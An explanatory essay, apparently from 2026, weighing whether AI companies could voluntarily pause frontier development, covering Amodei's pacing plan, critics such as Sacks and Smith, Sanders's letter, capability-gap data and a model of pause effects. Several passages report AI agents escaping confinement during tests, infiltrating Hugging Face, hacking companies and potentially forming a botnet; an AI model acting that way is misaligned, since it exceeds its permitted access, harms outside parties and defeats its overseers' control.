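# Could AI Companies Simply Stop? Objections to Voluntary Pauses and the Replies

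## What have AI companies asked for when they call for a slower pace?

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that its development should slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued the case at greatest length. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that they agreed with him. Their companies compete at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. Most of what they proposed depended on rivals slowing too or on governments arranging a slowdown. Critics, including the investor David Sacks, answered that executives who set the pace do not need anyone's permission to stop. A second objection is that a company that stops alone only loses ground to those that do not. Both objections are hard to judge without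 knowing what the companies asked for, which was mostly something less than a stop.

One cause of their alarm was that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, so each model might shorten the wait for the next. The other was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had repeatedly reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Claude models hacked into three companies, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

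### What a company can halt

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a company can halt one while the others continue. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from vast quantities of data, usually over weeks or months and on a very large number of chips. Next, in reinforcement-learning training, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The company then gives its own staff access to the model (internal deployment), often well before anyone outside can use it. Public release comes last. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused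 general releases.

A halt stops some activity until a set date or until somebody is satisfied that it can resume, while a slowdown lets the activity continue with more time or more checks between steps. A delayed release need not involve either, because development can carry on as before while the public waits. Musk raised this last option when he added, as paraphrased in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by outsiders but would do little about AI speeding up AI research, since the unreleased model can still help build its successor. It would slow that research only to the extent that the company lost income that pays for it. It also would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened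 during testing.

A company can slow AI research without delaying any release. In November, Anthropic adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. If such a model arrived every three months, the rule would keep the newest one out of that research for about 15% of the time, and the company could keep using the previous model throughout. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about it. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he now compared Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop because nobody in the car knows where the edge is, while Amodei's view depends on the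 assumption that going slower gives the driver time to find out.

### Stopping alone, together or on a condition

A voluntary pause is a company's choice to halt some part of AI development when no law requires it. The pause is unilateral if one company stops regardless of what its rivals do, and coordinated if several companies or countries stop together. Companies can also make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop or slow down if a stated condition is met.

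The effect of a conditional promise to pause depends heavily on the condition. A company that promises to stop training if its own model crosses some threshold of danger can test the model and act on the result without waiting for anyone else. If it promises instead to stop when its rivals stop, the promise has no effect until they do, and if they have made the same promise, each company may wait for the others. Someone must also be able to check that the rivals have stopped.

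"Pacing" is the companies' own word, and they use it for slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

### The calls of June and July

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark published on June 4, mostly presents evidence that AI is accelerating AI development. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code overstate productivity and that the speedup depends on how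 inefficient the starting program is. Humans still choose most of the research questions. Favaro and Clark worry that this acceleration could end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, though they say that AI has not reached that point and may never do so. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that such a process would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

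At the end of their essay, Favaro and Clark write that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and that Anthropic will help to build the systems that a credible pause would need. They add that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. These conditions would be hard to meet. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same terms, settle what triggers the pause and what lifts it, and be able to check on one another, although a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Felstead (2026) pointed out on the legal site Lawfare that antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause.

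Favaro and Clark's essay discusses a unilateral pause only briefly. One company could pause immediately, they write, but this would accomplish much less, because it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. Anthropic had therefore acknowledged in June that it could stop by itself, but it doubted that doing so would achieve much.

The next call came from employees of the leading companies, who published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*; the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers say that the companies believe they could be close to automating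 AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society may need to buy time. But each company and each country, they write, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

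So the letter contains no request to slow down now. thezvi considers this its main strength, because people could sign it without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down or how bad the danger was. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures work, signed it but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there should be a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger.

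The letter's clause about competitive pressure has become central to the dispute over whether companies could stop, but it is weaker than some accounts suggest. Competitive pressure gives a company a reason not to slow down, but the company can still do so if it is willing to accept the consequences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers acknowledge that no individual lab can "afford" to ease off, which is a stronger claim than the letter makes. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, described the obstacle as a lack of will, writing that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

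The signers were a small share of the companies' employees but included many of their most senior people. A rough early tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". According to Axios, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

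### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted more than an option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him. The agents in that incident did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

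Amodei also explained why he had not said this earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about how stronger models might go wrong. Current models, he argues, are worth studying, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies use the time for safety work.

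The plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
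3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic took on the first step, which concerns inspection, immediately and on its own, and called on governments to require it of the other companies. This step does not oblige Anthropic to delay training or releasing a model. Only the steps that need other parties limit speed. Amodei put inspection first because he thinks a promise about pace is worth little until somebody can verify it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily.

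Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement. He gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.) Only the first reason depends on who else is pausing, so the other two would count against a full pause even if every developer in the world joined it. That is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow or pause if others verifiably did. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier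 Essay*, a commentary by thezvi, asked Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

### Who agreed, and with what

Altman replied on the day of Amodei's September essay that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of executives' positions, reports that Altman has since made clear that pacing does not mean stopping. He expects progress to remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. On this account, the slowdown comes partly from doing safety work properly, which a company could begin without waiting for others. OpenAI had gone a little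 further a few days before Amodei's essay, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop".

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but said that a handful of entities must not control the process and that other countries, fields and academic researchers need a part in it. NDTV noted that he also wants room for both closed and open-source models to develop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction of Amodei's plan was correct and that the details needed working through.

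Not everyone agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on, told reporters that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company is already responsible for training its models no faster than is safe, has an incentive to do so, and has "the ability to take its own actions to ensure that happens".

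## What is the argument that the companies could simply stop?

Zuckerberg's point that a company can act by itself is also the main criticism of the executives who called for a slowdown. Critics say that if the people who run the leading AI companies think AI is moving too fast, they can slow their own work tomorrow. They argue that executives who ask for laws and agreements first give people a reason to doubt them.

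### The critics

Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, made this argument in June, soon after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs*, he imagined someone saying that the technology is so powerful that the world needs a treaty to slow it down. His advice to that person was to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself". Anthropic had made a milder request, for the option to pause and the means to verify a pause. But Smith's advice applies to that request too, since any company can already pause its own work.

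Smith does not share the fear. He told Axios that AI would change the economy over 25 years, not two and a half, and that entrepreneurs find it easier to raise money when people expect the change sooner. He also compared the calls for AI regulation to the last decade's debate about social media, when, as he remembers it, some companies said they wanted legislation and then opposed practically every bill in Congress. He warned against ideas "so grandiose that the chance of them being adopted is zero", and a company gives up nothing by promising to slow down under an agreement that nobody will ever sign.

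In an interview that the venture-capital firm a16z published in July as *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Sinofsky, who spent decades leading products at Microsoft, argued that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it. He also discussed why existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. If he is right, the companies have less reason to ask for new rules before they slow down. That would not settle whether they could slow down alone, or whether they would if they were really worried.

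David Sacks gave the fullest version of the argument. He was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March and now heads a council that advises the president on science and technology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay came out, Sacks answered it in a post on X, which the conservative news site Townhall (2026) reprinted. He wrote that his response, "go ahead", might surprise people.

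Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, arguing that the two companies have a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and that they themselves claim their lead is widening. If their unreleased models are scary enough to make them want to slow down, he supports the decision.

Sacks spent much of the post rejecting what the companies might get in return for slowing down, including a suspension of antitrust law, a regulatory approval process that would override product liability, and outside evaluators with the power to police competitors behind the frontier. He also disputed the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which he said was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. He argued that slowing down would be good business anyway, because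 customers want predictable products and a company whose AI enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims. Demanding a preferred set of rules as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system". He concluded that if the companies slow down, they will earn goodwill for the next conversation, and if they do not, everyone will know that the call was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that an industry shapes to suit itself) or an election-season trick.

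The next day Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he also said it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. He wanted Amodei either to say how the company would make its technology safe or to "step aside and let someone else lead it".

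If Amodei stepped aside, Anthropic would presumably keep training models under someone who worried less, and the danger Amodei describes would be no smaller. Sacks came closer to demanding a stop when he said, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", which applies to whoever runs the company. He also attributed a bleaker view to Amodei than the one Amodei states. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the risks of AI can never be exactly zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small" (quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

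### The same demand from people who fear AI

Senator Bernie Sanders means "just stop" literally, though the phrase could pass for a debating move from Smith and Sacks, who both think the alarm is overdone. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on August 10 (The Next Web, 2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face, reports from Anthropic and Meta that their own models had escaped control in similar ways, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He reminded them that each of their companies had promised to pause or halt in certain circumstances, and told them that the moment had come: "stand by your words. Pause AI development."

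Sanders's argument differs from Sacks's because it starts from what the companies said they would do rather than what their executives say they believe. A company that has promised to stop at some threshold is bound by that promise whatever its executives now believe about the danger. It also cannot reply that stopping alone is pointless, unless it made the promise conditional on others stopping too.

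A person can call on the companies to stop now and also want a law that makes them, as Sanders does. He told the executives that if they did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to freeze the building of new data centres until safeguards exist. The Next Web notes that AI legislation led by a progressive independent has little chance in the current Congress, which may be one reason to put the demand to the companies directly.

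Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, offered a more cautious version on November 30. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he told Axios, according to The News International. He called it very straightforward that "we should stop entirely" in that case, because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. Aligning a model means making it reliably do what its developers intend. Suleyman's condition concerns a company's own model, so the company can act on it without waiting for its rivals. But he did not say that the condition had been met, and his rule has no deadline, so a developer that has not yet aligned a model can always say that it is still trying.

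### The argument step by step

No critic sets out the whole argument in order, and Sacks comes closest. Put together, it looks like this:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether to train and release their next models. Nobody forces them to continue, and they need nobody's permission to stop.
2. The heads of both companies say that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to keep it safely under control.
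3. People who believe that their own work is creating a grave danger, and who are free to stop, will stop if they are acting rightly.
4. The companies have not stopped. They ask for new rules, and for restraint by others, first.
5. So either the executives do not believe what they say, or they believe it and are acting wrongly.
6. Someone who could show restraint at once, but offers it in exchange for rules they want, is putting pressure on the public.

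Step 4 should be narrower, because OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development in August, and Anthropic had delayed some training and releases by the end of November. A careful critic would say that the companies have stopped far less than their warnings call for.

The argument contains three separate claims: that the companies can stop, that they would stop if they believed in the danger, and that they are using the danger as leverage by making their restraint depend on regulation. People on both sides tend to answer one of these claims and assume they have dealt with the whole argument.

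### Can they stop?

The companies have largely conceded that they could stop. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a single company could pause immediately, and Altman went further on September 14. According to a Hebrew-language report, ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, he wrote that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, although they would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. He also wrote that no competitive pressure among American companies could justify recklessness. In interviews that weekend, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 and that, as a private company, it could make decisions that did not necessarily serve its shareholders. He said that anyone who thought money would prevent OpenAI from stopping misunderstood the company.

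Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development in August. According to ynet, the pause lasted two weeks and covered a large part of the company's development work.

Two weeks is not a very demanding test, because a company with money in the bank can easily get through it. A year would be harder. The company would have to keep paying for staff and data centres while customers drifted to newer products elsewhere, and its board or investors might replace the chief executive before the year was up. So far, Altman has offered only an assurance about money. His reasoning also suggests that some companies are more able to stop than others. If being private makes OpenAI freer to act against its commercial interest, then Anthropic, which Asianet Newsable described in September as about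 to begin the process of listing its shares, may soon be less free.

It also matters what stopping is supposed to achieve. Any company can halt its own training runs, but it is a much larger claim that AI as a whole would slow down as a result. Sacks relies on that larger claim when he tells the two companies that they are the ones setting the frontier. Smith doesn't need it, because he says only that people who think the car is going too fast should take their own foot off the accelerator. Evidence that rivals would catch up within months would therefore weaken Sacks's argument but not Smith's.

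To refute the capacity claim outright, someone would have to show that investors, directors or a government would override an executive who decided to stop. Even that would not refute the other two claims, which assume only that the companies have a little freedom to restrain themselves. An executive whose investors would never tolerate a year's halt can still delay a model by a month, and critics can still ask why he has not done so or why he wants something in return.

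### Would they stop if they believed it?

A fishing captain who thinks the fleet is emptying the sea can consistently ask the government for quotas and keep fishing until they arrive, if other boats will catch whatever he leaves. But if he smells fuel in his own engine room, he should turn the engine off, and he has no excuse for waiting for a quota.

The executives describe dangers of both kinds, but the consistency claim is much weaker when the worry is that competition is driving everybody too fast. A company may believe in that danger completely and still conclude that stopping alone would change little. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the companies nearest to fully automated AI research feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the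 other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Someone in that position keeps going and asks for an outside authority to bind everyone, which is roughly what Amodei and the signers of the July letter did.

The summer's incidents were internal problems. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whatever its rivals were doing, by not running the test that led to it or by containing that test better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. That concern applies to each company separately. Altman went further, according to ynet, saying that safety standards are not yet mature enough to push capabilities far beyond their present level and that even a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome is unacceptable.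 He can act on that view without any rival's consent.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the situation is now very dangerous, and that when one person or lab stops, others can follow more easily. In his view, nobody at a frontier lab can rationally keep doing capabilities research. He admits that this is not obvious and depends on how great the danger is. He would much prefer industry-wide coordination, and would prefer federal laws or treaties even more, but doubts there is time for them. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, did not agree in August that things had reached that point, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

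So the consistency claim holds only if executives who sincerely believe AI is dangerous also believe that their own company adds to the danger by continuing, and that stopping would reduce it by more than the company could by staying in the race. Amodei can deny this without hypocrisy if he thinks that a careful company at the front makes the outcome safer. He might be wrong, or might believe it because it is convenient.

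Inconsistency also does not prove insincerity. People often fail to act on what they believe, especially when doing so would be expensive, and step 5 allows for that. Sacks concludes from the companies' behaviour that they are pretending, while Sanders considers the same behaviour, takes their warnings at face value, and calls the companies "irresponsible and extremely dangerous". Neither conclusion is much evidence of how dangerous the models are. A critic who infers "there is nothing to fear" from "they do not stop" would have to assume that the executives know how dangerous the models are and that their actions reveal it. Sacks himself writes that he does not see what they see in the lab. The attack on Hugging Face happened whether or not the executives are sincere.

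### Is a conditional offer a form of pressure?

The conditionality claim could be true even if the executives believed every word of their warnings. People who sincerely fear a danger can still demand too much in return for acting on it. Sacks objects to what the executives demand, and that objection would stand even if his doubts about their sincerity were fully answered.

To succeed, Sacks has to show that the companies are withholding restraint until they get their rules, and that restraint would work without them. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Amodei made limits on speed depend on agreements with others, but he promised to admit outside evaluators at once and unconditionally. Altman said a day after Sacks's post that companies should not wait for legislation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he also said that OpenAI was already carrying out safety evaluations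 before major reinforcement-learning runs. These measures are modest compared with an industry-wide slowdown, so Sacks could reply that the companies are offering only the easy measures and withholding the rest.

Whether a company's restraint would work without the rules it asks for depends on the rule. "I will slow down if you do" is an ordinary condition when the aim is to slow everybody, because one company can't achieve that alone. "I will fix my unsafe model if Congress passes my bill" could fairly be called blackmail. The companies' actual requests fall between these. Sacks is right to be suspicious of rules for competitors behind the frontier, which look like a favour to the leaders. But if the leaders slowed down, those competitors would reach the frontier sooner, and rules that left them out would soon stop working. Replacing product liability with approval by a regulator is harder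 to justify as a condition for slowing down, since a company can delay a training run under either system.

Smith's complaint about grandiose proposals is another form of the conditionality claim, and in some ways a more awkward one for the companies. It holds if they have tied their restraint to a condition that will probably never be met, even if they want nothing improper. The companies could answer Sacks by dropping their requests for favourable rules, but to answer Smith they would have to slow down without an agreement or show that one is achievable. Dropping every request and carrying on as before would not satisfy Sanders either.

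### Sacks on slowing down and on China

Sacks's advice to the two companies is hard to reconcile with what he says about China. In a September 13 post, he told them to go ahead and slow down, but also wrote that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. The next day he told CBS News, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead."

He might say that Google, Meta and xAI could carry on while Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, so the United States would still be competing. But this conflicts with his claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier. The closer that claim is to true, the less difference there is between those two stopping and all American development stopping. If the others are close enough behind to hold off China, they are probably also close enough to keep AI advancing quickly when the two leaders slow down, in which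 case the leaders cannot control the pace by themselves.

A better defence is that slowing down is not the same as pausing. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers need six months to reach the American leaders' current capability, and that their speed does not depend on what the leaders do. If the leaders stop completely, their lead is gone in six months. If they continue at half the Chinese developers' speed, it lasts a year, and at nine-tenths of that speed it lasts five years. Sacks can therefore welcome a moderate slowdown and oppose a full pause without contradiction. He writes of trading "some raw power for reliability and predictability", and of gaining time for a more intelligent conversation about regulation than Sanders's "shut it all down". On this reading, however, he agrees with Amodei about speed more than his tone suggests. Amodei also wants to slow down without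 stopping, and gives the lead over authoritarian states as a reason not to stop. They differ mainly over the rules and agreements that Amodei wants to go with the slowdown.

Or perhaps Sacks is only holding the executives to their own words. He thinks the fear is a panic, so he may mean that they should slow down if they believe what they say, without recommending a slowdown himself. That would be consistent, but it would make his "I support your decision" rather hollow. He could also distinguish a voluntary slowdown, which he would permit, from a compulsory one, which he would oppose. That distinction is reasonable for someone who distrusts regulation, but it doesn't help him, because China would gain the same ground either way.

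One sentence in his post fits none of these readings. He told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is for you to agree not to build it". This is odd in a post that also warns against cartels, because an agreement between two competitors about what not to make might need the antitrust exemption he refuses them. It would also mean giving up the goal altogether, and if China raced ahead as he expects, any lead, however long, would eventually be lost.

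## Do the leading companies control the pace of AI?

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they set the frontier, so he expects it to slow down when they do. That would hold only until a rival caught up, and how soon that happened would depend on the size of the two companies' lead and how fast their rivals moved during the pause. An executive would also have to keep their company paused for long enough to matter.

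### How far ahead Anthropic and OpenAI are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows each company's best model in Epoch's data as of September 1, 2026, twelve days before Sacks published his post. The last column converts the gaps in score into time at 14 points a year, so 7 points is about six months.

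| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

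OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic, and no other company was within four months. Release dates show a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came out on March 5 and scores higher than both Moonshot's July model and Google's August model.

These scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash from 155.2 to 159.6, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 5 points. Developers can also tune their models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates such models. The table covers only released models, but the frontier includes models still in the lab, and outsiders cannot tell whether the gaps between those are wider or narrower.

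Rivals who publish their models matter a great deal for a long pause. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, anyone with the hardware can run it and the developer cannot recall it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. But it also puts the average gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so four months may be the low end. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek said in April that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

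A general index can also hide differences in the abilities people fear most. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at cyberattacks than it could have been, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*. Moonshot may therefore be closer to the leaders in offensive cyber capability than tests of its released models suggest.

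### The duopoly claim

When Sacks called the two companies a duopoly, the description fit their lead in capability better than it would have earlier. Google had led Epoch's index for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that November and December. In February 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro was still less than 2 points behind the leader, but by September Google was more than 5 points behind. Its best model in September came from Flash, its line of smaller models, so the score may understate what Google could build. Neither xAI nor Meta has led the index since September 2024.

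The claim looked weaker by the end of October, because Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new version of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Zvi pointed out that nobody outside Google could use the model yet. In mid-November, *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, which again put OpenAI and Anthropic together near the top. But a week later, *AI #196* described the feedback on Neon, another new Google model, as remarkably positive. On this evidence, there are two usual leaders and a third company that can sometimes match them. Meta and xAI are further back.

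The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Often a company was only replacing its own model. Of the 13 models that took first place between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. The turnover is therefore better evidence of how quickly models are overtaken than of how many companies are competing for the lead.

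Sacks also appealed to market share, which depends on whether one measures usage or spending. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Vercel is only one platform, with a particular kind of customer, but its figures show that a company can receive most of the spending while people use cheaper models for much of their work.

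It is harder to check the companies' claim, which Sacks repeated, that their lead is widening. Anthropic was more cautious in its October prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, and warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Epoch's two estimates of the open-weight lag, three months and then four, are too close together to show whether the lead is widening.

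Even a secure duopoly would not give the two companies the control that Sacks attributes to them. If two cement makers cut production, a newcomer may need years to build a plant. In AI, the other companies have already built their data centres and are training models, and several of them could match what the leaders hold back today in about half a year.

### How long a pause could hold the frontier

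Suppose the leading company is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *T* months. For simplicity, suppose also that both companies normally advance at the same speed. Let *r* be the rival's speed during the pause, as a share of its normal speed. If *r* is 1, the pause does not slow the rival.

Each month the rival closes *r* months of the pauser's *L*-month lead, so it draws level after *L*/*r* months and then advances the frontier itself. The frontier therefore stands still for the *T* months of the pause or for *L*/*r* months, whichever is shorter. When the pause ends, the pauser's lead is *L* − *rT* months, and a negative value means the pauser has fallen behind.

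All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| *L* (lead) | *r* (rival's speed) | *T* (pause) | Frontier stands still for | Pauser at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month ahead |
| 1 month | 1 | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months behind |
| 4.5 months | 1 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months behind |

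The bottom two rows use leads close to those in Epoch's September data. If Anthropic had stopped alone that month, OpenAI would have caught up in about a month or less. If both had stopped, Moonshot and Google would have needed four to five months. So any control belongs to the two companies together, and Sacks's "you guys" has to mean both of them. OpenAI had even less control by itself when it paused part of its development for two weeks in August. Fable 5 already ranked above every model OpenAI had released, so on that measure OpenAI's *L* was zero.

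The two leaders also duplicate each other's work. In October OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. Anthropic published its own refutation, which Claude had found, at about the same time. If either company had been pausing, the other would still have produced the result.

A pause can delay AI by more or less than the time for which the frontier stands still. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six, a rival working at half the leader's usual pace (*r* = 0.5) draws level after four months and advances the frontier by one month in the last two. Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by six months, so the delay is five months. If the pause makes the rival faster, with *r* at 1.25, the rival draws level in seven weeks and finishes 5.5 months beyond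 the old frontier, so the delay is only half a month. With *r* at 1.5, the rival finishes seven months beyond the old frontier, so the pause has sped AI up.

The calculation assumes that the normal speed of AI progress stays the same. If AI is accelerating AI research, as the companies say, a gap that took four months to open may take less than four months to close. However, Epoch's frontier scores have risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, so they don't yet show this acceleration.

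### Whether rivals would slow down or speed up

The main reason to expect *r* to be below 1 is that followers learn from leaders, so they have less to copy if a leader stops. Followers read the methods leaders publish and can train their own models on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique called distillation.

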